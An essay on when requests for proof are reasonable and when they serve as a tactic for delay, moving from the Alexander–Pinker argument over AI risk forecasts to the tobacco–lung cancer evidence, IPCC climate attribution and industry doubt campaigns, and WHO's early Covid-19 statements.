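A modal year, meaning the single most likely one, is also a weaker prediction than it sounds. Suppose a forecaster gives human-level AI a 15% chance of arriving before 2027, 20% in 2027, 14% in 2028, 10% in 2029 and 41% after that. The modal year is 2027, but the forecaster thinks there is a 65% chance that it comes later, and the median (the point by which it is as likely as not to have happened) falls in 2029. Pinker does mention that the authors' medians were "somewhat longer", which gave careful readers the information they needed. It is also reasonable for readers to remember the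 year when the scenario is called *AI 2027*.

Alexander similarly overstates a doubt of Pinker's. In *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI* (2026), he writes that with each new GPT model Pinker seemed to find it "implausible that AI would get more intelligent than it was already". His evidence includes a 2023 interview in which Pinker said, "I doubt it will improve exponentially." But someone could doubt that and still expect steady progress. Alexander's example from 2022 is stronger. By his account, Pinker guessed that larger models would keep failing at simple sums about trophies on a table. GPT-4 did them easily.

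Most of Pinker's objections have nothing to do with certainty. Marginal Revolution's *Steven Pinker on existential risk* (2023) quoted his complaint that people who fear AI start from a couple of assumptions and then add "one dubious assumption after another". If each step is doubtful, the conclusion is improbable, and one can say so without demanding proof. In 2026 he argued that these people treat intelligence as a single quantity that can grow into "perfect omniscience". He said that any intelligent system is good at some problems and bad at others, and can learn about the world only by observing it and experimenting.

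Alexander answers that his argument doesn't require an omniscient AI. He says that GPT-6 is more intelligent than GPT-3 in the ordinary sense of the word and that later models will be more intelligent still, and he sees no reason for progress to stop just short of the human level. He adds that models which are better at translation also tend to be better at sonnets and at forecasting politics, often without special training in those skills. This seems right and is a good reply to the claim that intelligence isn't one thing, but it answers the objection about experiments less completely. Alexander mentions an unreleased OpenAI model that solved Navier-Stokes, a famous problem about the equations of fluid flow, but a mathematical proof doesn't require experiments. Whether AI could build a working pathogen or win a war depends partly on how much trial and error that would take and whether people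 would notice.

One of Pinker's objections is to the number itself: Robbins (2026), in *Ayn Rand Scores the Alexander-Pinker Brawl*, quotes him as calling such probabilities "moods with decimal points". That's a fair description of 99.99%, but "one in three" is less precise, and "preposterous" is also an estimate, just without a figure. Robbins, who judges the exchange in the voice of Ayn Rand, gives Alexander's odds as 25% to 30%, a narrower range than the one Pinker reports.

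She also says both men think AI is dangerous and want governments to regulate it rather than ban it. If she's right, they could argue about which regulations are worth their cost without agreeing on the probability.

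## Tobacco: asking for proof after the evidence was strong

Nobody can yet say who is right about AI, so it's hard to tell a reasonable request for more evidence from an excuse for delay. The argument over cigarettes is easier to judge because it is over. Smoking causes lung cancer, and millions of pages of company files show what some of the people who asked for proof believed at the time. (It was also an easier question than the one about AI, since there were already thousands of deaths to count.)

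### The evidence in 1950

Recorded deaths from lung cancer in England and Wales rose from 612 in 1922 to 9,287 in 1947. To look for the cause, Doll and Hill interviewed patients in twenty London hospitals for *Smoking and Carcinoma of the Lung* (1950). For each patient with lung cancer, they also interviewed one of the same sex and about the same age who was in hospital for something other than cancer. In this kind of study, called a case-control study, researchers start with people who are already ill and look back for what they did differently.

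Of the 649 men with lung cancer, 2 were non-smokers, compared with 27 of the 649 men without cancer. The odds of being a smoker were therefore about 14 times as high among the men with lung cancer, though this figure is very rough because it depends on just two non-smokers. Heavy smoking was also more common among the smokers with lung cancer, 26% of whom had been smoking the equivalent of at least 25 cigarettes a day, compared with 13.5% of the smokers without cancer.

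The interviewers nearly always knew who had cancer, and they might have pressed those patients harder about smoking. But they had also interviewed 209 patients whom they wrongly believed to have lung cancer. These patients smoked about as much as everyone else without the disease, and much less than the real lung cancer patients, so the interviewers' expectations can't explain the result.

In Doll and Hill's study, smokers with lung cancer were less likely to say they inhaled than smokers without it (61.6% compared with 67.2%), the reverse of what one would expect. The gap disappeared in a larger comparison that allowed for age and sex, but inhaling still seemed to make no difference. Doll and Hill reported this even though it didn't fit, and concluded that smoking was "an important factor" in producing lung cancer.

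Many people weren't used to accepting a cause on statistical evidence. According to *Medicine and the Public*, a history of the British debate, Ernest Kennaway's earlier work had also pointed to cigarettes but had little influence because statistical correlation didn't yet seem a legitimate way to explain a disease.

### "No proof"

On January 4, 1954, American tobacco companies ran an advertisement called "A Frank Statement to Cigarette Smokers" in more than 400 newspapers. They promised to pay for research into smoking and health and said they believed their products were not harmful. They also cited "distinguished authorities" for the claim that "there is no proof that cigarette smoking is one of the causes" of lung cancer.

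In *The Significance of Selection in Prospective Investigations*, Korteweg (1956) accepted that nobody would ever "furnish mathematical proof" that smoking causes lung cancer. He thought action was justified if there were strong indications that smoking was an important cause and a very low probability that something else was the main one. In his view, the indications were already very strong, and every failed attempt to show that smoking was not to blame made another main cause less probable.

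Korteweg and the companies agreed that there was no proof in the strict sense, but Korteweg stated a standard that evidence could meet. The companies didn't say what would satisfy them, and the default while the companies waited was that people kept smoking.

### Fisher's hidden factor

R. A. Fisher, who had invented much of modern statistics, raised a better objection in the late 1950s. He suggested that some inherited factor might make people both more inclined to smoke and more prone to lung cancer. Smokers would then get more lung cancer even if cigarettes were harmless, and quitting wouldn't lower their risk. He noted that identical twins were more alike in their smoking habits than fraternal twins, and he emphasized Doll and Hill's odd result about inhaling. The twin data were evidence that genes affect smoking, but not that the same genes affect cancer.

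A randomized experiment would have settled whether smoking causes cancer. Researchers could have picked thousands of young people, made a random half of them smoke for decades, and counted the cancers in each group. Randomization would have spread the hidden factor Fisher proposed, and every other hidden difference, about evenly between the two groups. But the experiment would have been unethical, so anyone who insisted on it was demanding proof that no one could provide.

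### Cornfield's inequality

In 1959 the statistician Jerome Cornfield and five colleagues took Fisher's suggestion seriously and asked how strong the hidden factor would have to be.

Suppose smoking is harmless. Let a be the risk of lung cancer for people with the factor and b the lower risk for people without it. Let p₁ be the share of smokers who have the factor and p₀ the share of non-smokers who do. The smokers' risk divided by the non-smokers' risk is then

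R = [b + p₁(a − b)] / [b + p₀(a − b)]

If people without the factor never got lung cancer, b would be zero and R would equal p₁/p₀. Any cancer among people without the factor adds the same amount to the top and the bottom of the fraction, which pulls the ratio towards 1. Therefore

**p₁ / p₀ ≥ R**

Smokers had about nine times the lung cancer risk of non-smokers, so a factor other than smoking could explain the difference only if it was at least nine times as common among smokers. If 10% of non-smokers had the factor, at least 90% of smokers would need to have it. If 12% did, more than 100% of smokers would need to have it, so the factor couldn't explain the difference.

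The factor must also raise the risk of cancer at least ninefold, because even if every smoker had it and no non-smoker did, the ratio of risk between the two groups would only be a/b. In practice it would have to raise the risk by much more than that, as some hypothetical shares of smokers and non-smokers with the factor show.

| Non-smokers with the factor | Smokers with the factor | How many times it must multiply the risk of lung cancer |
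|---|---|---|
| 1% | 50% | about 21 |
| 5% | 60% | about 54 |
| 10% | 95% | 161 |
| 10% | 80% | no number is high enough |

Statisticians still use a later version of this argument. *Using large language models for sensitivity analysis in causal inference* (2026) describes the E-value, which VanderWeele and Ding proposed in 2017. It is the minimum strength of the links a hidden factor would need with both the exposure and the disease to explain a result, assuming the two links are equally strong. For a ninefold risk, the E-value is about 17.5.

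An experiment deals with all hidden factors at once, including those nobody has thought of. Cornfield and his colleagues couldn't do that, but they could describe what a hidden factor would have to be like to explain the link between smoking and cancer. They wrote that "no such agent has been found or suggested," a line quoted in *Semiparametric sensitivity analysis* (2021). This argument from the absence of evidence is fair, because a trait nine times as common among smokers, with a huge effect on cancer, would probably have turned up when researchers compared smokers with everyone else.

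Fisher was partly right about genes. *A simple sensitivity analysis for observational studies* (Zhang and Small, 2026) reports that geneticists in 2012 found variants on chromosome 15 that affect smoking and also directly affect lung cancer. But among people who smoke the same amount, having two copies multiplies the odds of lung cancer by only about 1.7. Even if every smoker had two copies and no non-smoker did, this effect alone could make smokers' odds of lung cancer at most about 1.7 times those of non-smokers.

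Chance was also unlikely to explain the ninefold figure. A large American study that began in 1959 matched 36,975 smokers with similar men who had never smoked regularly. In 122 of the pairs, exactly one man died of lung cancer, according to *Stochastic Sensitivity Analysis for Matched Observational Studies* (2026). He was the smoker in 110 of those pairs and the nonsmoker in 12, a ratio of about 9.2. Zhang and Small put the lower end of the ratio's 95% confidence interval at about 5. Even at that value, Fisher's gene would have had to be five times as common among smokers as among nonsmokers.

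A large difference isn't always enough to rule out a hidden factor, though. In 1976 Ewan Cameron and the Nobel laureate Linus Pauling reported that terminal cancer patients who took vitamin C lived about 210 days, compared with about 50 for similar patients who didn't. Randomised trials later found that vitamin C had no effect. Doctors seem to have judged the patients who took it terminally ill at a much earlier stage, so they had longer to live from that point. The timing of that judgement was an obvious candidate for the hidden factor, and its effect was strong enough to explain the difference.

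People disagree about how much Cornfield's inequality helped refute Fisher. *Generalized Cornfield conditions for the risk difference* (2014) credits it with settling the matter. *Causality and causal inference in epidemiology* argues that the trend over time mattered more, because lung cancer had become far more common within a few decades and a population's genes don't change that fast.

Cornfield and his colleagues used both arguments and several others. Zwahlen (2009), in *Cornfield on cigarette smoking and lung cancer and how to assess causality*, points out that they were informally weighing each finding by its likelihood ratio. For example, the statistician Joseph Berkson had suggested that the non-smokers who joined these studies might have been unusually healthy at the start. If so, the gap between them and the smokers should have shrunk over time, but it grew. Zwahlen says Cornfield's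 group couldn't truly refute every objection but did show that smoking was a much more probable explanation than any alternative.

### The Surgeon General's committee

A study group that included members of the American Cancer Society and the National Cancer Institute had already concluded in 1957 that the evidence met the strictest legal standard, establishing "beyond a reasonable doubt" that smoking was a cause of lung cancer. *Two Surgeon General's reports on smoking and cancer* (Parascandola, Weed and Dasgupta, 2006) describes how health charities asked President Kennedy in 1961 for a commission on what the government should do. His officials hesitated, saying that people still disagreed about how much lung cancer was due to smoking, and Surgeon General Luther Terry decided to begin with another review of the science.

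Campaigners reasonably saw this as another delay, but Terry wanted a verdict that nobody could dismiss as biased. He drew up a list of about 150 scientists who had taken no public position on smoking and let interested organisations, including the industry's Tobacco Institute, veto any of them. He then chose ten from the remaining names.

The Public Health Service published *Smoking and Health* in January 1964. The report identified smoking as a cause of lung cancer in men, although researchers had not produced lung tumours in animals with tobacco smoke, except possibly in dogs. All seven studies that had followed people over time linked smoking to the disease. The report also identified smoking as a cause of cancer of the larynx, but found the evidence insufficient for cancers of the oesophagus and bladder.

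Smoking also causes cancers of the bladder and oesophagus. Parascandola and colleagues found that neither the 1964 committee nor its successor in 1982 called smoking a cause of a cancer when pooled case-control studies showed less than a threefold increase in the odds. That may be a sensible rule for an official finding, because a weak association is easier to attribute to something else. But the rule left out both of these cancers, and a smoker in 1964 who took "insufficient evidence" to mean "safe" would have been wrong about both.

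### Hill on when to act

Austin Bradford Hill, Richard Doll's partner in the 1950 study, gave a lecture in January 1965 on how to get from an association to a cause. Hill (1965), in *The Environment and Disease*, listed nine things to consider:

- strength, or how much more common the disease is among exposed people
- consistency between different researchers, places and methods
- specificity, or whether the exposure goes with one disease in particular
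- temporality, meaning that the exposure comes first
- a gradient, with more disease at higher doses
- biological plausibility
- coherence with what else scientists know about the disease
- experiment, such as seeing whether people who stop smoking do better
- analogy with causes already known

Hill called these considerations "viewpoints" and said that none was indispensable. He thought they helped in judging whether any other explanation is as likely as cause and effect. Many courses now teach them as a checklist, which *The missed lessons of Sir Austin Bradford Hill* criticizes.

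Hill's best example is a nickel refinery in South Wales. Among about a thousand workers and pensioners, 16 died of lung cancer in ten years, compared with an expected number of about 1, and 11 died of cancer of the nasal sinuses, compared with an expected number of less than 1. Nobody had identified the substance responsible, and until shortly before he spoke no animal experiment had helped. Hill doubted that anyone in his audience would hesitate to call this proof of a grave industrial hazard.

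Hill also answered the "armchair critic" who says of smoking, "you can't prove it, there may be such a feature". Like Cornfield, but without the algebra, he argued that any feature that explained so large an excess of lung cancer would have to be so closely tied to smoking that it "should be easily detectable". If nobody can find it or plausibly suggest what it is, Hill thought, we may reject the objection.

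Hill then argued that how strong the evidence must be before acting depends on the action. Slight evidence might be enough to restrict a drug for morning sickness, because a mistaken restriction would do little harm. Fair evidence might justify replacing a suspect oil in a workplace. He wanted "very strong evidence" before making people stop smoking, or give up fats and sugar they enjoy. These are action thresholds, and they are higher where a false alarm would do more harm. By the same reasoning, printing a warning on a packet should take less evidence than a ban. Yet the first American warning, which Congress required from 1966, said only that smoking "may be hazardous", two years after the committee had called it a cause of cancer.

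Hill ended by saying that all scientific work is incomplete and that later work may overturn it, but that this doesn't give us "a freedom to ignore the knowledge we already have", or to postpone the action it seems to demand. He meant that there will always be more to find out, so the fact that something is still unknown can't by itself be a reason to wait. He didn't mean that any suspicion justifies action, since he had just explained why some actions need very strong evidence.

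### What the companies believed

In 1969, someone at the tobacco company Brown & Williamson wrote an internal proposal on how to handle the health issue. "Doubt is our product," the person wrote, because it was the best means of competing with the "body of fact" in the public's mind. By itself, the memo shows that its writer wanted to keep a controversy going, but not quite that the writer thought cigarettes caused cancer, since people can promote doubts they share.

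Other documents show more clearly what people believed at the time. In 1958 three scientists from the British tobacco industry toured American companies and laboratories and reported that, with one exception, the people they met believed that smoking causes lung cancer. In 1972 an official at the Tobacco Institute described the industry's strategy over nearly twenty years as "creating doubt about the health charge without actually denying it". Saying "there is no proof" fits that description because it reassures readers without claiming that cigarettes are safe.

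The US government sued the main tobacco companies for racketeering, and in 2006 a federal judge, Gladys Kessler, ruled against them. She found that they had known for decades that smoking caused disease and had conspired to deceive the public, with intent to defraud. An appeals court upheld most of her decision in 2009. Because it was a civil case, the government only had to show that its claims were more likely true than not, but her opinion runs to more than 1,600 pages and is based on a long pattern of conduct.

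Fisher was also a paid consultant to British tobacco manufacturers, but historians usually treat him as sincere. He proposed a specific alternative explanation, looked for relevant data, and made arguments under his own name that other statisticians could answer. He was wrong, and his reputation made him very useful to people who may not have believed him.

His words alone wouldn't have shown which kind of sceptic he was, because Fisher, the companies and Korteweg could all have said that nobody had proved smoking causes lung cancer. We can tell them apart only by knowing what each of them believed in private and what they did when evidence came in. In Nieman Reports, the public health researcher David Michaels describes a sponsor in another industry that wasn't waiting for evidence. The American Petroleum Institute raised more than $20 million for a study of benzene, which causes leukaemia,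 and wrote in internal documents beforehand that the study was expected to show that current exposure limits posed no significant risk. Michaels isn't a neutral witness, because he fought industry consultants over safety rules when he was a government official.

However, a person's motive doesn't affect how good their argument is. Cornfield and his colleagues could answer Fisher without knowing who paid him, and the same answer would have worked against a company lawyer who made the same argument. But they thought the industry had affected how people judged the evidence. They wrote that if the same findings had concerned a new product, without a large industry "skilled in the arts of mass persuasion" behind it, people would generally have considered the matter beyond dispute.

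### What the archives leave out

Internal documents are about the best evidence of intent available, since people wrote them without expecting the public to read them. But company lawyers withheld some files as privileged, and people tend to quote the most damning lines from millions of pages.

A bigger problem is that the public mostly gets to read the files of companies that lost or settled lawsuits. Suppose 100 industries ask for proof that their products are harmful, and 20 of them are hiding what they know. If the courts open the files of 16 of those 20, but only 4 of the 80 honest ones, then 80% of the open archives will reveal a deception, even though only 20% of the industries were deceptive. The tobacco papers show that a demand for proof can be a deliberate strategy, but we can't use them to estimate how often it is.

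## Climate: a standard of proof that kept rising

Doll and Hill called smoking "an important factor" in lung cancer and left readers to judge how sure they were. Climate scientists have been more explicit about their doubts. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that reviews climate research for governments, uses a fixed vocabulary, known as calibrated language, in which "likely" means a probability above 66%, "very likely" above 90% and "extremely likely" above 95%. Readers can still misjudge these words, but the definitions show how much doubt the scientists have. Opponents of cutting emissions often asked for certainty anyway.

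### Attribution from 1990 to 2021

The easiest question to follow over time is attribution, or how much of the warming so far people have caused. Nobody can rerun the 20th century without cars and power stations, so researchers run climate models with different combinations of causes and compare the results with instrument records. According to the IPCC's *Fourth Assessment Report* (2007), a change can be attributed to a cause only if it matches the response that well-tested models give for that cause and is inconsistent with physically plausible alternatives. Cornfield's group had treated Fisher's hidden factor in much the same way.

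In 1990 the evidence that humans were warming the climate was still weak. The Congressional Research Service's *Evolving Assessments of Human and Natural Contributions to Climate Change* (2021) quotes the IPCC's first report, which found that the past century's warming was about as large as natural swings in climate and "could be largely due to natural variability". But natural swings and other human influences might instead have hidden a larger greenhouse warming. The IPCC didn't expect unequivocal detection of greenhouse warming for a decade or more, and warned that the world would by then be committed to considerably more warming.

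A sceptic in 1990 had decent reasons to reserve judgement. Temperatures were flat or falling from about 1946 to 1977, and in 1974 the US National Science Board was still discussing the cause of a cooling trend.

In 1995 the IPCC concluded that the balance of evidence suggested "a discernible human influence on global climate". In 2001 it judged that greenhouse gases had likely caused most of the warming of the past 50 years, and in 2007 it raised this to very likely, partly because it had longer records, more kinds of observation and more complete models. In 2013 it judged it extremely likely that human influence was the main cause of warming since the mid-20th century. Moving from exactly 66% to exactly 95% would raise the odds from about 2 to 1 to 19 to 1, which takes evidence with a combined likelihood ratio of about 10.

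In 2021 the IPCC dropped the percentages and called it "unequivocal" that human influence had warmed the planet. Carbon Brief's *IPCC: How the AR6 WG1 summary for policymakers compares to its predecessor* quotes Ed Hawkins, one of the IPCC authors, calling this "a statement of fact" at a briefing. The claim had also changed slightly, since people could have warmed the planet without being the main cause. The IPCC's figures support the claim that they were the main cause. Its best estimate of human-caused warming since the late 19th century was 1.07°C, while natural drivers such as the sun and volcanoes had changed the temperature by at most 0.1°C in either direction.

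### The petroleum institute's plan

In December 1997 governments negotiated the Kyoto Protocol, under which rich countries were to limit their emissions. The following April, Joe Walker of the American Petroleum Institute, the oil industry's trade association, circulated a draft plan for opposing it. The plan, *Global Climate Science Communications Action Plan* (Walker, 1998), lists people from Exxon, Chevron, an electric utility and several advocacy groups as contributors.

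Opponents of the Kyoto treaty had mainly argued that it would be expensive and would put the United States at a disadvantage. Walker's team considered these arguments valid, but thought they let others portray the country as putting its lifestyle above "the greater concerns of mankind". Showing that the science didn't support the treaty would give the country "a stronger moral position". In the team's survey of 1,100 "informed Americans", 58% said they were more likely to oppose Kyoto after hearing that some scientists saw too little evidence of long-term, human-caused change. The team decided to lead with an argument about proof because it expected that to work better than the argument about cost, though the cost argument may have been sound.

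The plan defined victory as the point when average citizens and the media "recognize" uncertainties in climate science. It proposed recruiting five scientists who were new to the debate, spending $600,000, plus advertising costs, on a media campaign, and spending $5 million over at least two years on a data centre as an alternative to the IPCC. The team would measure progress by opinion surveys, the share of articles that raised questions about climate science, and the number of teachers and students reached. None of these measures depended on what researchers found, so the campaign would have counted as a success even if researchers had resolved the uncertainties, as long as the public still believed in them.

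This document is less damning than the tobacco files. Walker's team wrote that nobody knew "for sure" whether the climate was changing or whether humans had any influence on it, and that most "true climate scientists" thought the science didn't support Kyoto. They may have believed that. The document was also a draft that still needed funding, and by itself it doesn't show how much of the plan anyone carried out. AP's *Climate disinformation leaves lasting mark as world heats* reports that someone leaked it to The New York Times that year.

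### The Luntz memo

Frank Luntz, a pollster, gave Republican politicians similar advice in a memo that circulated in 2002. "The scientific debate is closing [against us] but not yet closed," he wrote, in the version quoted in CorpWatch's *Memo Exposes Bush's New Greenwash Strategy*. He expected voters to change their views on global warming if they came to believe the science was settled, so he advised Republicans to "continue to make the lack of scientific certainty a primary issue" and emphasise "acting only with all the facts in hand". Taken literally, this would require 100% certainty before anyone acted, and nobody ever has all the facts. Like Walker's team, Luntz thought economic arguments worked badly on the people he most wanted to reach.

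Luntz defended the passage in a 2006 Frontline interview, *Frank Luntz*, saying he wrote it around 1997 or 1998, when "the science was uncertain". But the memo also discusses a November 2001 decision about arsenic in drinking water, so he or his firm was still using the passage after the IPCC had reached "likely". The passage was accurate even then, because a claim with a 66% probability is uncertain, but it was a mistake to treat that uncertainty as a reason not to act.

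Luntz told Frontline that he would no longer include the paragraph. He said his own reason for opposing Kyoto was that he thought the United States would keep to limits that other countries would ignore. That objection would stand even if the science were certain. In 2019 he told a committee of Senate Democrats, "I was wrong in 2001," according to The Washington Post (2019). In his written statement, *Testimony of Dr. Frank I. Luntz* (2019), he described Americans as convinced that climate change is real and man-made, but unwilling to pay for measures without a "meaningful, measurable impact".

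### Did the standard rise?

Demands for proof, or plans to encourage them, appeared both before and after these two documents. According to the Senate Budget Committee, Exxon decided in 1988–89 to "emphasize the uncertainty" in conclusions about the greenhouse effect, and coal and electricity companies set out in 1991 to "reposition global warming as theory (not fact)". The Senate Environment and Public Works Committee's *Global Warming Alarmism Reaches A Tipping Point* (2007), a speech by the Republican senator James Inhofe, quotes the geologist C. Robert Shoup as finding that human-caused warming didn't yet meet "basic scientific standards of proof". In 2014 the physicist Steven Koonin argued in The Wall Street Journal that climate science was not settled. He accepted that people influence the climate, and thought the open question was how it would change over the next century.

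| Year | The IPCC on the cause of warming | Probability | What opponents or doubters wanted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1990 | "could be largely due to natural variability" | none given | 1991, coal and utilities: treat warming as "theory (not fact)" |
| 1995 | "discernible human influence" | none given | 1998, Walker: knowing "for sure" that the climate is changing and humans affect it |
| 2001 | mostly greenhouse gases, "likely" | above 66% | 2002, Luntz: "all the facts in hand" |
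| 2007 | mostly greenhouse gases, "very likely" | above 90% | 2007, Shoup: "basic scientific standards of proof" |
| 2013 | mainly human influence, "extremely likely" | above 95% | 2014, Koonin: better knowledge of how the climate will change |
| 2021 | human influence "unequivocal" | stated as fact | 2019, voters as Luntz described them: a "measurable impact" from any measure they pay for |

The claim that needed proof changed over time. Opponents first wanted proof that people were warming the planet at all, then of how much they would warm it, and finally that a given policy would help. The last column doesn't show that opponents raised the standard of proof each time scientists came close to meeting it. It quotes different people, chosen because they were blunt, and none of them named a probability that would have been enough. A demand in 1998 to know something "for sure" was already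 as high as a standard can go.

Some of that movement was reasonable, because the later questions matter more for policy. Scientists in 1979 expected a doubling of carbon dioxide to warm the planet by roughly 1.5°C to 4.5°C, and the IPCC gave the same likely range in 2013. By then scientists were much more confident about what had caused past warming, but their uncertainty about future warming had barely shrunk.

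People who wanted action sometimes treated a mild outcome as impossible. A reply to Koonin, *On eve of climate march, Wall Street Journal publishes call to wait* (2014), argued that the "only uncertainty" in climate projections was between "harmful warming and catastrophic warming". Stephen Schneider, a climate scientist who was very worried himself, had written in 2002 that nobody could yet rule out "either mild or catastrophic outcomes".

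### What governments agreed in 1992

Most of these demands came after governments had formally rejected the argument behind them. At the Earth Summit in Rio de Janeiro in June 1992, governments adopted a declaration containing Principle 15. It covers threats of serious or irreversible harm to the environment, and says that a "lack of full scientific certainty shall not be used as a reason" to put off cost-effective precautions. Article 3.3 of the UN climate convention, which countries began signing at the same meeting, applies the idea to climate change, but uses "should not" instead of "shall not". It also adds that climate policies should be cost-effective "so as to ensure global benefits at the lowest possible cost".

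Governments agreed to this wording when the evidence on attribution was at its weakest. The IPCC had most recently concluded that the warming might be largely natural. The United States ratified the convention that October. A policy of acting "only with all the facts in hand" was hard to reconcile with the convention.

Both texts rule out only one bad argument for delay. They don't settle how probable a threat must be or what counts as cost-effective, so a government that thinks a carbon tax costs too much can refuse to adopt one and still comply. Neither text requires companies to prove that their emissions are harmless, as some versions of the precautionary principle would.

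### Doubt as a tactic

In *Scientific Certainty Argumentation Methods (SCAMs)* (2008), Freudenburg, Gramling and Davidson explain demands like these in general terms. They argue that science can show a hypothesis is false but can't prove one true, and that most findings are probabilistic and ambiguous. An industry that can stop agencies from regulating until a rule is unambiguously "justified" can therefore defeat most rules or delay them, often for decades, and keep the profits in the meantime.

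Suppose an agency is considering 100 chemicals, each with a 70% chance of being harmful. If it requires 95% confidence of harm before restricting a chemical, it restricts none of them, although about 70 are harmful. If it requires only more than 50%, it restricts them all, including about 30 harmless ones. Under the stricter rule, a manufacturer only has to keep the figure from reaching 95%, without showing that its chemical is safe or even bringing the 70% down.

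This works only where the default is to allow something. In one of Freudenburg's own cases, doubt kept imported Canadian drugs illegal.

Freudenburg and his colleagues call their review exploratory, and it looks at controversies that others had already documented. This sample probably overstates how often the tactic works, because a rule that passes despite doubts rarely becomes a famous controversy. In 1987, for instance, governments agreed in Montreal to cut chlorofluorocarbon production before scientists had firmly established that these chemicals caused the ozone hole over Antarctica. Only a few companies made them, and substitutes were within reach.

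*Reexamining Climate Change Debates* (Freudenburg and Muselli, 2013) applied the idea to climate science. American news media often reported claims that the IPCC exaggerates. Freudenburg and Muselli expected the opposite bias, because findings of serious climate disruption face much harsher challenges than reassuring ones. If alarming findings have to meet a higher standard of proof, some true ones will be left out, and if the consensus is wrong, it is more likely to understate the problem. They concluded that the evidence favoured their view.

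One later result modestly supports the claim of bias. In 2021 the IPCC narrowed its likely range for the warming caused by a doubling of carbon dioxide from 1.5–4.5°C to 2.5–4°C. The bottom of the range rose more than the top fell, so the new evidence did more to exclude mild outcomes than severe ones. But a single revision can't show that the bias exists across the field.

### More science, more argument

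Sarewitz (2004), in *How science makes environmental controversies worse*, argues that disputes like this are mainly about values, and that research can deepen them. He starts with the 2000 US presidential election, which depended on Florida, where George W. Bush's certified lead over Al Gore was 537 votes out of almost six million. More than 175,000 ballots hadn't counted because they seemed to show no vote for president, or more than one. In an unofficial recount of those ballots, the winner depended on the criteria for a valid vote.

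Sarewitz imagines asking scientists to resolve the disputed 2000 presidential vote in Florida. Statisticians would model the error rates of voting machines, psychologists would study confusing ballots, and materials scientists would test how ballot paper behaved when punched. Each side would prefer the discipline whose methods helped its candidate. Instead, the courts settled the dispute in 36 days without establishing who had received more votes, and most people accepted the outcome because they accepted the procedure.

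Daniel Sarewitz argues that environmental disputes suffer from an "excess of objectivity". There are so many sound findings that each side can assemble a set that fits its values. A climate modeller might emphasise that warming could make storms worse, while a disaster researcher might emphasise that losses are growing because more people build in risky places, and both can be right.

Sarewitz also describes a plan to measure ocean warming by sending sound across long distances underwater. Biologists worried that the sound would harm whales. A National Research Council review could not confirm this or entirely rule it out. Oceanographers took the review as permission to go ahead, and biologists took it as support for their objections. Demands for certainty come from both political sides. Sarewitz notes that conservatives were more likely to call the science sufficient for burying nuclear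 waste at Yucca Mountain, while liberals were more likely to call it sufficient for cutting emissions.

One of Sarewitz's predictions has held up well. In 2004, satellites and weather balloons seemed to show less warming in the lower atmosphere than thermometers showed at the surface, and sceptics cited the gap. Sarewitz wrote that resolving it "would not really solve anything". By 2007 the IPCC considered the discrepancy largely reconciled, but the political argument continued.

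His comparison with Florida is weaker. Counting failed there because the margin was tiny compared with the number of doubtful ballots. If Bush had led by 500,000 votes, a count would have settled the matter whatever people's values were. Climate research has produced some results that clear. In 2004 Sarewitz could write that scientists disagreed about how much of the warming greenhouse gases had caused, but they no longer seriously dispute this. He also thought that ending the deliberate manipulation of facts would make little if any difference to these controversies, while Walker's team was asking for millions of dollars on the opposite assumption.

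The two explanations are compatible. A company can oppose a treaty because of its interests, as Sarewitz would expect, and then argue about certainty because that persuades more people, as Freudenburg would expect. Walker's plan describes both steps.

### Whether certainty brought action

The IPCC says its 1995 report provided "key input" to the Kyoto negotiations, so governments negotiated binding targets on the basis of a finding with no probability attached. In March 2001, about two months after the IPCC had strengthened its conclusion to "likely", President George W. Bush rejected the treaty. The United States joined the Paris climate agreement in 2016, left in 2020, rejoined in 2021 and left again in January 2026, while the IPCC only became more confident. Global carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels were about 60% higher in 2021 than in 1990. They might have been higher still without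 the reports, but greater certainty wasn't enough to bring them down.

Part of the explanation is that attribution was only one of the things people needed to know. Suppose someone thinks that human-caused warming, if it is real, has a 40% chance of doing serious damage. If their confidence that it is real rose from 66% in 2001 to 95% in 2014, their estimate of the overall risk rose from 26% to 38%. That should have changed their mind about a carbon tax only if the risk at which they would support one lay between those two estimates. If they would support the tax at a 10% risk, they should have supported it in 2001, and if they required 60%, they should still have opposed it in 2014.

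Cost and fairness seem to explain much of the delay in the United States. In July 1997, nine months before Walker circulated his plan, the Senate voted 95 to 0 against signing any treaty that exempted developing countries from new limits or would seriously harm the American economy. Bush gave the same two reasons for rejecting Kyoto, although he also mentioned that climate science was incomplete when he declined to regulate power plants' carbon dioxide. A country that produces a tenth of the world's emissions and cuts them alone can remove at most about a tenth of the problem. For that country, the action threshold is about ten times as high as it would be if every country made the same cuts.

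Companies had been promoting uncertainty since the late 1980s, and their campaigns may still have made that Senate vote easier. The European Union, which had the same IPCC reports, opened a carbon market in 2005, so the state of the science can't explain why the United States did less. The difference could come from stronger industry campaigns, different interests and values, or both, and nobody has a good way to separate their effects.

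Falling costs have also changed what countries do. The cost of solar power fell by about 85% during the 2010s, and solar farms spread quickly even in places such as Texas, where many politicians still opposed climate policy.

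## Pandemics: waiting for evidence and acting too soon

Governments have argued about carbon dioxide for more than thirty years, but they have only weeks to respond to a new virus, because the number of infected people can double every few days. Many waited too long to act on Covid-19. The American government may have acted too soon in 1976, when it vaccinated more than 40 million people against an epidemic that never came.

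### "No clear evidence"

On January 12, 2020, the World Health Organization (WHO) linked an outbreak in the Chinese city of Wuhan to a seafood market and reported "no clear evidence of human to human transmission" (*Novel Coronavirus*, 2020). Science Chronicle (2020) quotes WHO as also saying that month that "not enough is known" to draw definitive conclusions about how the virus spread. Together the two statements meant that it was still unclear whether the virus spread between people, but someone who saw only the first could easily think it did not.

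WHO repeated the phrase in a tweet on January 14. The same day, its technical lead told reporters that there may have been limited transmission among the 41 confirmed cases, mainly within families. According to WHO's timeline, the technical lead added that this would not be surprising, given experience with related viruses such as SARS. KFF's *WHO Warns Of ‘Limited’ Human-To-Human Transmission Of New Coronavirus In China* quotes a Reuters report with "has been" in place of "may have been". Business Insider reports that a mid-ranking official posted the tweet out of concern that the warnings were getting ahead of the findings from China.

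Months later, the Fox News headline *WHO haunted by January tweet saying China found no human transmission* left out the tweet's words "clear" and "evidence." By then the tweet's critics, like the people it had misled, were reading "no clear evidence" of human transmission as no human transmission.

The lack of evidence was only slightly reassuring. Officials were monitoring 763 contacts and had reported no infected health workers, but symptoms can take two weeks to appear, and Chinese scientists had identified the virus only days earlier.

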